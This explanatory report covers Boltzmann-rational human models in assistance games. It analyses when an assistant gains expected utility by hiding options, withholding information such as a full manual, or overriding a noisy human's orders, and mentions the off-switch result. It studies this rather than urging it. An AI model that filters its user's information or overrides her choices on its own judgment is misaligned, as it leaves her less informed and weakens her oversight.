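# Boltzmann-rational human models and the incentive for AI assistants to filter options and information

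## The assistant, the noisy human and the two kinds of filtering

A Boltzmann-rational human model is a formula for how a person chooses. The modelled person usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, more often when the options are close in value. AI researchers use the formula to predict how people will act on what an assistant shows them. An assistant that predicts a person this way can sometimes expect a better outcome if it hides options or withholds information, even if it shares the person's goals completely.

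*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A user wants to run a terminal command and does not know whether to add flag 1 or flag 2 (a flag is a setting typed after the command). One flag is worth 0 to her and the other is worth either 1 or 7, in units of how well things go for her. The four possible situations are equally likely. Her assistant can open either the full manual page, which gives the exact value of both flags, or a short summary, which only names the better flag. If she reads only the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

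Whether opening the manual is the safe choice depends on how the user makes a decision from what she has read, even though neither page contains an error and the manual contains everything in the summary. So the assistant needs some model of how she makes that decision.

### Assistance games

The formal setting for the problem is the assistance game, a model in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that most later work builds on. The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world and parameter θ, which determines what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the assistant knows only how likely each value is. In every round, both players see the state of the world, act, receive the same reward and see what the other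 did. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for what each player does after each possible history) with the highest expected total reward.

In their toy example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.52, and that the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who acted as if the robot weren't there would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. The robot, expecting her to act that way, would infer only that θ is above one half, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, but a robot that takes this to mean she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. Playing well can therefore require the human to take a small loss to teach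 the robot her preferences.

The framework appeals to safety researchers mainly because the assistant and the human share a reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales up methods for solving these games, says they remove incentives for deception, since the assistant gains nothing from an outcome the human would dislike. An assistant could still restrict what the human sees for her benefit, but the 2016 model could not represent this because both players always see the whole state of the world.

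Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption. In a partially observable assistance game, each player receives an observation in each round instead of seeing the state itself. The probability of each pair of observations depends on the new state and on what both players just did, so the assistant's actions can change what the human sees. The players may also have private information, which one observes and the other does not. The assistant has none if someone could work out its observations from the human's alone.

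Assistance games differ in what each player knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the human sees a state that is hidden from the assistant, and the assistant sees only what the human does. In the manual-and-summary game, the assistant sees exactly what the user sees and knows her preferences, so any reason it has to choose the summary must come from the way she chooses.

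### The Boltzmann formula

A Boltzmann-rational human picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Written out for an option a, with the sum running over every available option b:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b))

Here U(a) is the utility that the person expects from a, given everything she has observed so far. In a game with many rounds, it includes discounted future rewards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she ignores utility and chooses at random. As β grows without limit, her probability of choosing an option with the highest expected utility approaches 1.

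With only two options, the chance of picking the better one depends on the gap between their utilities and simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). For the three gaps that matter to the user with the two flags, at β = 1:

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Chance of picking the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Widening the gap from 1 to 4 reduces the error rate by about 25 percentage points, but widening it from 4 to 7 reduces it by less than two, because hardly any error remains.

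The formula depends only on the product of β and the utility gap between options, so a gap of 1 at β = 4 produces the same behaviour as a gap of 4 at β = 1. A value of β therefore means nothing until the units of utility are fixed. As long as β is finite, every option with a finite utility, however poor, gets some probability, and the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The economist Gerard Debreu objected to these constant odds in 1960. A near-copy of an existing option should draw most of its takers from the option it resembles, but under the formula the probability of every existing option falls by the same proportion.

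The modelled person reads, updates her beliefs and computes expected utilities correctly, and the noise affects only her choice. So if the manual in the flag example does worse in the model, the cause is entirely the utility gaps that it reveals. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example partly by suggesting that a long manual is easier to misread than a short summary. That is plausible about people, but their formula has no term for length or difficulty.

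The formula predates AI assistants and was not originally a theory of mistakes. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959) treated choice as inherently probabilistic, and the economist Daniel McFadden (1973) derived the same expression from people who choose perfectly. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes travellers in McFadden's model who each take whichever of the car, the bus or the subway suits them best, for reasons the analyst can only partly see. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the share of travellers who take each mode follows the formula exactly. In this version, β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part, so a lower β means the analyst is missing more. The same equation can therefore describe an error-prone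 individual or a crowd of consistent people with varied tastes.

Computer scientists adopted the Boltzmann model for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm that assumes perfect choice has to rule out a person's true goal after a single mistake, while one that assumes Boltzmann choice only lowers that goal's probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) assumed a human of this kind, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "noisily expert". The solution to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own game, however, was the best joint play, with a human who never makes mistakes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the game that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational.

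### What information is worth to a perfect chooser

Saying that an assistant withholds something requires a way to compare what the human sees with what she could have seen. The standard comparison comes from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if someone with the first could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing the true state of the world, and the reverse is impossible. The manual is more informative than the summary because anyone with the manual can cross out the numbers to get the summary, but nobody can recover the numbers from the summary. Some pairs of signals can't be ranked. For example, a note that identifies only the better flag can't be produced from a note that gives only the size of the gap (1 or 7), or vice versa.

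Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a signal from which another can be produced by adding noise is at least as good in every decision problem. He showed the converse only for cases with two possible states, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein soon settled it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. The special case in which the alternative is no signal at all is the classic theorem on the value of information: free information never lowers a perfect chooser's expected utility. In symbols, with s for the signal and a for the action,

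E[ max over a of E(U(a) | s) ] ≥ max over a of E(U(a))

The left side is her expected utility if she looks first and then takes the best action for what she saw. The right side is her expected utility if she chooses one action without looking. She could always look, ignore what she saw and take that same action, so looking cannot lower her expected utility.

Emmons and colleagues give a numerical example of this. An assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The user then either runs an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't, or does nothing, which is worth 0. With logging switched off, she can't tell whether the installation worked. Running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment when the installation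 worked and does nothing otherwise, which has an expected value of 0.5.

Blackwell's theorem is about what a decision maker could achieve with a signal. His definition compares the losses that are attainable with each signal, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* likewise says that every decision maker "can attain" at least as much with the better one. A perfect chooser does attain it, but a Boltzmann-rational human may not. Her choice probabilities follow automatically from the expected utilities in front of her, so she can't see new information and then choose as though she hadn't. If the information brings the expected utilities of two options closer together, her error rate rises. The proof requires that a decision maker be able to ignore information, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to her.

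Information can still help a Boltzmann-rational user, even without the guarantee. Suppose a user with β = 1 faces the same remote machine. Without the log, she runs the experiment 38% of the time, and her expected value is about −0.19. With the log, she runs it 73% of the time after a success and 12% of the time after a failure, and her expected value is about 0.25. The log improves her position by roughly 0.44, close to the perfect chooser's 0.5, because she learns from it which action is better. The manual's extra information is about stakes, meaning how much better the best option is, rather than which option is best. At β = 1, the user does slightly better on average with the summary than with the manual.

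### Observation interference, and options that disappear

Emmons and colleagues use Blackwell's comparison to define a kind of assistant behavior that is wrong, or at least suspicious. An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward, but would have given the human a more informative signal whatever she did. The requirement of equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, so an assistant that skips a status report because it is putting out a fire is not interfering. Opening the summary does count as interference, because opening the manual instead would have changed only what the user knows.

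Interference in this sense is compatible with honesty. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time. She is more uncertain than she had to be but isn't misled, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". But few users know their assistant's policy, so this is a favourable case.

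Knowing the assistant's policy can turn an apparent loss of information into a gain. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and the assistant deletes the versions it knows will clash with her other programs. Taken alone, each deletion tells her less about what is available, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns from the shortened list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense. Like the value-of-information theorem, the proof gives the human the more informative signal and lets her blur it herself if that helps. It assumes that the human plays optimally. Knowing the policy doesn't help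 the user with the two flags, because an assistant that always opens the summary reveals nothing about the flags by doing so.

Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to interfere: to pass on its private information, to draw out the human's preferences by changing the choice she seems to face, and to compensate for her irrationality, which is the subject here.

An assistant can compensate for the human's noisy choices in two ways, both of which this report calls "filtering". Removing an option makes a choice unavailable or invisible to the human, as when a travel assistant shows three of the forty flights on a route. Withholding an observation gives her a less informative signal but leaves her options unchanged. The user who gets the summary, for example, can still type either flag. The CUDA list is a borderline case. By the formal definition the assistant has tampered with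 an observation, but the user can't install a version she doesn't see listed, so in effect it has removed an option. Emmons and colleagues also simulate a shopping game that works this way. The shopper perceives a hidden product as having a value of minus infinity, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, she never picks it.

The two kinds of filtering act on different parts of the Boltzmann formula. Removing an option deletes its term from the sum in the denominator, which raises the probabilities of the remaining options by the same factor. Withholding an observation keeps every term but changes the expected utilities inside the exponentials. A human who always chose the option with the highest expected utility would gain from neither kind of filtering if her assistant knew nothing she didn't, because removing options never makes a better one available and she can ignore useless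 observations.

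## Removing options from a person who chooses with error

An assistant that knows what every option is worth to its user can protect her from a bad choice by leaving her only the best option. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with any finite reliability β, no other menu has a higher expected value. The calculation changes if the assistant might be wrong about the options' values.

### When the assistant knows every utility

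Write V for the user's expected utility with all the options in front of her, which is each option's utility times the chance that she picks it, added up. Now suppose the assistant removes option j, which is worth U(j) and which she would have picked with probability P(j). The probabilities of the remaining options all grow by the factor 1 / (1 − P(j)). Her new expected utility is

V without j = (V − P(j)·U(j)) / (1 − P(j))

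and subtracting V gives the gain from the removal:

gain = [P(j) / (1 − P(j))] × (V − U(j))

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on the second. Removing an option helps her if its utility is below V, hurts her if its utility is above V, and changes nothing if the two are equal. Because V is the utility she gets on average, removing an option can help her even if the option is good and others on the menu are worse.

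Since V is an average, at least one option lies below it unless all the options are equally good. Removing that option raises the average, which may leave other options below the new average. An assistant that keeps removing such options will be left with only the best option, or several that tie for best. This holds for every finite β. A higher β makes the gain smaller, because a more reliable user was already getting close to the best option.

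Economists reached this result before anyone applied it to AI assistants. Sheshinski (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Socially Optimal Limits on Choice in a Self-Selection Model*, showed that adding an option changes expected utility by the probability that a person picks it, times the difference between its utility and the average utility without it. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that a planner who knows that everyone has the same preferences should impose the best option, whatever kind of mistakes people make. So the extreme conclusion holds for any person who sometimes picks a worse option when a better one is available, not only for people who fit the Boltzmann formula.

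The formula does determine how much each removal is worth. Take three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and a user with β = 1:

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the option worth 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and 0 | 66.5% | 1.575 |
| 2 and 1 | 73.1% | 1.731 |
| 2 and 0 | 88.1% | 1.762 |
| 2 only | 100% | 2.000 |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 0.731 |

Removing the middle option gains 0.186, while removing the worst gains only 0.156, because the user rarely mistakes the worst option for the best. If the assistant removes the worst option, she still picks the middle one 27% of the time and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.27. If it removes the middle option instead, she picks the worst 12% of the time and loses 2 each time, for an average loss of 0.24.

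This ordering depends on β. A user who chooses nearly at random picks the worst option almost as often as the middle one and loses more utility by picking it, so removing the worst option helps more. For these utilities, this holds when β is below about 0.88. Above that, the assistant gains more by removing the middle option.

These figures count only the utility of the option she ends up with, and the conclusion reverses if the noise in her choices is part of her preferences.

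An assistant that leaves the user only one option has made the choice for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the human's option to stop the assistant. In that game, an assistant certain of the utilities will preserve this option only if the human is perfectly rational.

### When one bad option has to stay

An assistant usually can't remove every option. The user can still close the window, give up on the task or do nothing, and sometimes that is the worst outcome. A bad option that can't be removed changes which of the others are worth keeping.

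Online shops face the same problem. *Assortment Optimization with Visibility Constraints* (Barré, El Housni and colleagues, 2023) studies which products a shop should display to customers who choose by the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the multinomial logit model. The shop wants revenue, so a product's price replaces the utility that a benevolent assistant would care about. Talluri and van Ryzin showed in 2004 that the shop earns the most by displaying every product priced above a certain threshold. The best display often has several products because the shop can't remove each customer's option to leave without buying. A second product takes some sales from the most expensive one, but it also brings in sales from some customers who would have left.

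An assistant can have the same reason to keep a second-best option. Suppose the options are worth 2, 1.5 and 0, and the option worth 0 is "give up", which is always available. If the assistant removes the option worth 1.5, the user's expected utility is 2 / (1 + exp(−2β)). By the rule above, the assistant should keep that option if this expected utility is below 1.5, which is true when β is below about 0.55. At β = 0.3, the user gets 1.366 with the second-best option and 1.291 without it. At β = 1, she gets 1.671 with it and 1.762 without it.

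The less reliable user should get the longer menu here. Many of her errors would otherwise lead her to give up, and when the second-best option is available, she sometimes chooses that instead. The more reliable user seldom gives up, so adding the second-best option mainly draws her away from the best one.

### When the assistant may be wrong

Suppose one of two options, A and B, is worth 3 more than the other. The user knows which is better but chooses with error. The assistant is 80% sure that A is better.

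If the assistant removes B, the user gets the better option 80% of the time, for an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 above the value of the worse one. If it leaves both, she picks correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3β)), and her average is 3 times that probability. The assistant should therefore remove B only if she would pick correctly less than 80% of the time. Setting her probability equal to 0.8 gives exp(3β) = 4, so the threshold is β = ln(4) / 3, or about 0.46. At β = 1, she picks correctly 95% of the time and the assistant should leave both options. At β = 0.2, she picks correctly only 65% of the time and does better with A alone.

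More generally, if the assistant is right with probability r, it should remove the option it thinks is worse when

β × gap < ln( r / (1 − r) )

For a gap of 3, the dividing line moves as follows:

| How sure the assistant is | It should remove an option if β is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 1.53 |

The user's mistakes alone don't justify removing an option, because the assistant makes mistakes too and has to compare its reliability with hers. That comparison also depends on how much the options differ in value. If the difference were 6 instead of 3, an assistant that was 80% sure should remove an option only if β were below 0.23, because the user would be more likely to notice the larger difference. The assistant might also be more likely to notice it, in which case r would rise too.

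Medical guidelines raise this problem in practice and are Manski and Sheshinski's main example. A panel that writes a guideline knows which treatment is better for most patients with a given age, history and test results. A clinician sees more about the individual patient but may misjudge it. Suppose the panel's treatment is better for 80% of such patients, and the wrong treatment is equally bad for every patient. Leaving the decision to clinicians is then worthwhile only if they pick the better treatment more than 80% of the time. Manski and Sheshinski note that a clinician's estimates can be far off without doing harm, as long as the errors don't change which treatment looks better.

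Counting correct choices is enough only when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose there is an 80% chance that A is better by 1, and a 20% chance that B is better by 10. At β = 1, the user picks correctly 73% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, or 78.5% of the time overall. An assistant that kept only A would be right slightly more often, 80% of the time. But if the worse option counts as 0, keeping only A gives an average value of 0.8, keeping only B gives 2.0, and leaving both gives 2.58. The assistant should therefore let the user choose, even though she would be wrong more often than it would.

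This pattern is common under the Boltzmann formula because a person's errors are concentrated on decisions where the options are close in value. An assistant's errors instead occur where its information is poor, which may be where a great deal is at stake. Manski and Sheshinski make the underlying point with a formula for the loss from any policy, which multiplies the probability of choosing each option by how far that option falls short of the best. They complain that behavioral economists have mostly documented that people choose badly and have seldom measured the resulting losses.

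### How an assistant could come to know better

An assistant that learns what its user wants by watching her make noisy choices can end up choosing better than she does, because it can remember her repeated choices and the noise averages out over them.

With the same two options and a gap of 3, a user with β = 0.2 picks correctly 65% of the time. Suppose the assistant starts out considering each option equally likely to be better. After watching her choose once, it assigns a 65% probability to her choice being the better option, so removing the other would leave her exactly as well off as letting her choose again. If she makes three choices with independent errors and all three agree, the probability rises to 86%, and the assistant should remove the other option. If they split two to one, the probability is 65% and removing an option has no benefit. Keeping the option she chose most often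 is right 71% of the time after three choices and 76% after five.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders chosen with Boltzmann noise, and the robot decides each time whether to follow the order or do something else. It knows which features of an action might matter to her but not how much she cares about each. A robot that updates its beliefs after every order and takes the action with the highest expected value does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational.

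Their simulations gave the human ten possible orders and ten features to care about. When she was less rational, the robot eventually gained more by deciding for itself, but the gain took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted. But a robot that was missing some of the features she cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders.

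Removing options can stop an assistant from learning, a drawback that doesn't arise in Milli and colleagues' model. Their robot observes every order, including the ones it overrides, so it keeps learning. An assistant that has cut the menu to one option learns nothing from the user's "choice". If it removed the wrong option after three unlucky picks, the user's later behavior on that menu won't correct the mistake. The one-off comparison of reliabilities leaves this out, so it makes removal look somewhat better than it would be in a long relationship.

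### One menu for several possible tastes

With more than two options, an assistant that is uncertain about its user's tastes has to decide how many options to keep as well as which ones. The economics of menus is useful here because it studies how a planner should design one menu for a population with different tastes. The assistant faces the same calculation, since it averages over the tastes its user might have just as the planner averages over the tastes in the population.

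Sheshinski showed that when people choose completely at random, a designer with no budget to balance should offer only the option that is best on average. The designer should offer every option when people choose very reliably, so that each can find what suits them. He then applied the formula to retirement. A government sets one level of consumption for people who work and another for people who retire, without knowing how much any individual dislikes working, and each person chooses between the two with error. In his calculations, the government did best by eliminating the choice even at what he called surprisingly low levels of irrationality.

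It would be natural to expect the best menu to grow steadily between those extremes, with each increase in β adding an option to the ones already there. Manski and Sheshinski show that it need not. Their example has three people and three shops on a line, where each person loses the square of the distance to the shop they pick. The people are at −0.5, 1 and 2, and the shops are at 0.5, 1 and 1.6, so each person has a different favorite. For one user who is equally likely to be any of the three people, the best menu changes with β like this:

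| β | Best menu |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | Middle shop only |
| About 0.16 to 0.28 | Left and middle shops |
| About 0.28 to 2.4 | Left and right shops |
| Above about 2.4 | All three shops |

(These switching points follow from the locations printed in the paper. Its text reports different ones, which those locations don't reproduce, but the conclusion that the menus aren't nested is the same.)

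The middle shop is the best choice for someone who picks at random, yet the assistant removes it over a wide range of β. As a compromise, it is useful mainly when the user can't reliably find her favorite. Once she can usually tell the left shop from the right one, she mostly chooses the middle shop by mistake, when one of the other two would suit her better. A user in the middle loses only 0.25 without it, since the left shop is almost as close. At high β, users rarely make this mistake, so the assistant keeps the middle shop to avoid that 0.25 loss.

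To apply this, an assistant would need to know the possible tastes, how likely each is, and β. A moderate error in any of them could lead it to drop the wrong option. Manski and Sheshinski doubt that real planners have this knowledge. People's choices are the main evidence for both their preferences and their mistakes, and the same choices usually fit many combinations of the two. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that economists should treat the planner as boundedly rational too.

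Whether a shorter menu helps also depends on the kind of mistake people make. *Optimal menu when agents make mistakes* (Mikhalishchev, 2023) compares people who misjudge the options with people who misjudge their own tastes. More noise can justify a shorter menu when people misjudge the options. When they misjudge their own tastes, the designer should respond to noise by making the options more alike, so that a wrong choice does less harm. The menu should still have at least as many options as there are tastes in the population, unless people have no idea what they like.

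### Hiding products in a simulated shop

So far the user has known the utility of every option. In the shopping game that Emmons and colleagues simulate, the user and the assistant each know something that the other doesn't, so removing an option can also discard information.

The game has five products. Each has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its utility is their sum. The shopper sees only the first attribute of each product. The assistant sees only the second attribute, and only for some products, which gives it private observations. It hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the shopper then chooses among the rest by applying the Boltzmann formula to their first attributes. Both players receive the utility of the product she picks.

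For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest scores, where a product's score is its second attribute if the assistant has seen it and the average of 0.5 if it hasn't. Emmons and colleagues prove this with a symmetry argument. Since the assistant knows nothing about the first attributes, the shopper is equally likely, from its point of view, to pick any product it leaves visible. Which products it hides therefore has no effect on the first attribute she can expect to get. It affects only the average second attribute of the remaining products, which is highest when the products with the lowest scores are hidden.

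Hiding another product raises the average second attribute of those that remain, if the assistant has seen any second attributes, but leaves the shopper with fewer first attributes to choose among. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off with 30,000 random trials in each setting. In one set of runs, they gave the assistant two private observations and varied β from 0.01 to 100. In the other, they varied the number of private observations from zero to five.

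At β = 0.01, the assistant did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for the shopper. As β rose, hiding that many was no longer best, because the shopper could make good use of what she saw. The assistant had reason to hide more products when it had more private observations, and no reason to hide any when it had none.

At both ends of the β range, expected utility can be calculated exactly as the first attribute of the product she picks plus the average score of the visible products. At β = 0, the first attribute averages 0.5 however many products are visible. At infinite β, she picks the product with the highest visible first attribute, which averages n / (n + 1) when n products are visible. An assistant with two private observations that hides one product removes the lowest of two random numbers and 0.5, which is 0.292 on average. The four remaining scores then average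 (2.5 − 0.292) / 4 = 0.552, so the total at infinite β is 0.8 + 0.552 = 1.352.

| Private observations | β | None hidden | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.333 | 1.300 | 1.250 | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.052 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.208 |
| 2 | infinite | 1.333 | 1.352 | 1.333 | 1.292 | 1.208 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.083 | 1.167 | 1.250 | 1.333 |
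| 5 | infinite | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.417 | 1.417 | 1.333 |

With two private observations, hiding four products raises a random shopper's expected utility from 1.000 to 1.208. A perfectly consistent shopper also gets 1.208 under this policy, because only one product is left to choose, but she would get 1.333 without help. Hiding one product is best for her, and it gains only 0.019.

That small gain comes from information, since a shopper with infinite β never makes a mistake about what she can see. By hiding a product, the assistant crudely tells her that its second attribute is low. In this game, then, the assistant's private information creates the incentive to hide products, and noise in her choices strengthens that incentive.

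### Why noise alone is not enough

In the rows with no private observations, hiding products never helps. This holds beyond the five-product shop, because an assistant that knows nothing about the options can only remove them blindly, which never helps a Boltzmann-rational user whose β stays the same.

Removing an option at random lowers her expected utility on average, unless β = 0 or all the options are equally good. Removing option j changes her expected utility by P(j) × (V − U(j)) / (1 − P(j)), where P(j) is her probability of choosing j, U(j) is its utility, and V is her expected utility from the full menu. Without the division by 1 − P(j), the gains from removing below-average options and the losses from removing above-average ones would cancel exactly, because V is the average utility weighted by her choice probabilities. The division gives extra weight to the options she is most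 likely to pick, which are the best ones, so the losses outweigh the gains. For example, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, the full menu gives her an expected utility of 1.575. Removing the best, middle or worst option leaves her with 0.731, 1.762 or 1.731 respectively, which averages 1.408.

In this game, an assistant with "no private observations" knows nothing about the individual products. If it could see their first attributes, as the shopper does, it would still have no private information, but it could hide every product except the one with the highest first attribute. That would raise the random shopper's expected utility from 1.000 to 1.333. So noise can justify removing options when the assistant knows no more than the user, but only if it knows enough to tell which options are worse.

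A fixed β also assumes that people choose just as precisely from forty flights as from three. Manski and Sheshinski think it plausible that people judge options less accurately as the menu gets longer. If so, even removing options blindly could help, because the user would make fewer errors among the remaining options, which could make up for the lost ones. Experiments would have to test whether real people behave this way.

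The simulated shopper also infers nothing from a product's absence, although an absence can be informative. Suppose she knows that the assistant has examined products 1 and 2 and always hides the product with the lowest score. If the assistant hides product 4, both examined products must have second attributes of at least 0.5, so she should expect about 0.75 from each. If it hides product 1, she should expect about 0.61 from product 2, compared with 0.5 from the products the assistant hasn't examined. A perfect chooser who made these inferences would get an expected utility of more than 1.352 when the assistant hides one product. Her expected utility would be higher still, about 1.40, if the assistant hid nothing and told her the two numbers it had seen.

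## Withholding information from a person who chooses with error

An assistant can also leave every option in place and change only what the user knows about them. In the flag example, it does this by opening the summary, which only names the better flag, instead of the full manual. It picks a page before it knows anything about the flags, so it can't remove the worse one in advance.

### What each page does at β = 1

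Emmons and colleagues work through the example for a user with β = 1. If the assistant opens the manual, half the time she learns that the better flag is worth 7, and she picks it with probability 0.9991. The other half of the time she learns that it is worth only 1, and she picks it with probability 0.7311. The worse flag is always worth 0, so her expected utility is

½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.7311 = 3.862

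If the assistant opens the summary, she always expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks it with probability 0.9820, which gives her

4 × 0.9820 = 3.928

A user who never made mistakes would get 4 with either page. Mistakes therefore cost this user 0.138 on average with the manual and 0.072 with the summary, and the cost falls in different places:

| Value of the better flag | Error rate, manual | Error rate, summary | Average loss, manual | Average loss, summary |
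|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| Both cases together | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.138 | 0.072 |

With the summary, she chooses as if 4 were at stake every time. That makes her much more reliable when only 1 is at stake and slightly less reliable when 7 is. A high-stakes mistake loses her seven times as much as a low-stakes one, but the summary prevents about fifteen low-stakes mistakes for every high-stakes mistake it adds, for a net gain of 0.066.

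### When knowing the stakes helps

The summary wins here because of the particular numbers. To see when it wins in general, suppose the user knows which of two options is better, and write Δ for the gap between them. Her expected utility, measured from the value of the worse option, is the gap times her chance of choosing correctly:

G(Δ) = Δ / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The manual gives her the average of G over the possible gaps, while the summary gives her G at the average gap. If G is convex (curves upward) over that range, the average of G is higher, so she does better with the manual. If G is concave (curves downward), she does better with the summary.

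The sign of the second derivative shows which way G curves. Write x for βΔ and p for her chance of choosing correctly, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The derivative of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so

G′(Δ) = p + x·p(1 − p)

G″(Δ) = β·p(1 − p)·[2 − x(2p − 1)]

Everything outside the square brackets is positive. Inside them, x(2p − 1) is 0 when the gap is 0, grows with the gap, and reaches 2 when x is about 2.4. So G is convex when βΔ is below about 2.4 and concave above that. At that value, the user picks the better option about 92% of the time.

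If all the possible gaps are below 2.4/β, an assistant should therefore tell the user the stakes. If they are all above it, the assistant does better to hide them. When some gaps are on each side, as in the flag example, the curvature alone doesn't settle the matter and the assistant has to calculate both averages. Here are five pairs of equally likely gaps for a user with β = 1:

| Possible gaps | Expected utility with the manual | With the summary | Better page |
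|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.769 | 0.731 | Manual |
| 1 and 3 | 1.794 | 1.762 | Manual |
| 3 and 5 | 3.912 | 3.928 | Summary |
| 1 and 7 | 3.862 | 3.928 | Summary |
| 0.1 and 7.9 | 3.975 | 3.928 | Manual |

The last row may be surprising, since the gaps there differ even more than in the original example. With a gap of 0.1, the user chooses almost at random, but she loses almost nothing when she chooses wrongly. Her average loss at a known gap is Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)), which is 0 when the options are equally good, rises to a maximum of about 0.278/β when βΔ is about 1.28, and then falls towards 0. The most harmful thing she can learn is that the gap is moderate, large enough for a mistake to matter but small enough for her to make one often.

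With the original gaps of 1 and 7 and β = 1, the tangent to G at a gap of 4 lies above G everywhere else between 1 and 7. Any page that names the better flag and sometimes moves her estimate of the gap away from 4 therefore gives her lower expected utility than the summary does, even if it gives only partial information about the stakes.

In the standard setting of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026), a decision maker takes the action with the highest expected utility. Information can't hurt this perfect chooser, because the utility she can expect is a convex function of her beliefs. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) uses the same property to compare how much people value information. One person values it more than another if the first person's value function minus the second's is convex. A perfect chooser and a Boltzmann-rational user can't be ranked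 this way. Learning the stakes doesn't help the perfect chooser, who picks the better option anyway, but it helps the noisy user when the gaps between options are small and hurts her when they are large.

### Fewer mistakes or cheaper mistakes

*Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example of information that hurts a Boltzmann-rational user. She chooses between two actions with β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Half the time, the first action is better by 4. Otherwise, the second is better by 5 or 3, with equal probability. If she learns only which action is better, her expected utility is 64/17, or about 3.765. If she also learns by how much, it falls to 2110/561, or about 3.761. The difference is 2/561, about 0.1% of her expected utility.

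They attribute this to the curvature of the choice probability. Learning that the gap is 5 instead of the average of 4 raises her chance of choosing correctly from 94% to 97%, while learning that it is 3 lowers it from 94% to 89%. In this example, the loss at 3 outweighs the gain at 5.

When she already knows which option is better, hiding the stakes always lowers her overall error rate, because her chance of choosing correctly is concave at every positive gap. But it doesn't always raise her expected utility. With gaps of 1 and 3 at β = 1, the summary cuts her error rate from 15.8% to 11.9%, yet her expected utility is higher with the manual, because she makes fewer mistakes at the larger gap, where each one loses three times as much utility. An assistant trained to minimize its user's mistakes would therefore hide the stakes more often than one trained to maximize her expected utility.

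This distinction also separates a benevolent assistant from a seller. Feng and colleagues mainly study an online platform whose only goal is to get the user to say yes, for instance to a purchase. The platform's payoff is the probability of a yes, which is concave wherever the user leans towards yes. The platform can therefore always do best by putting every product she ought to buy under a single badge, which hides how good each one is. It may then add some products that she ought not to buy. A benevolent assistant has a reason to group the good products this way only when βΔ is large, and never has a reason to add the bad ones.

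### Every β has such a game

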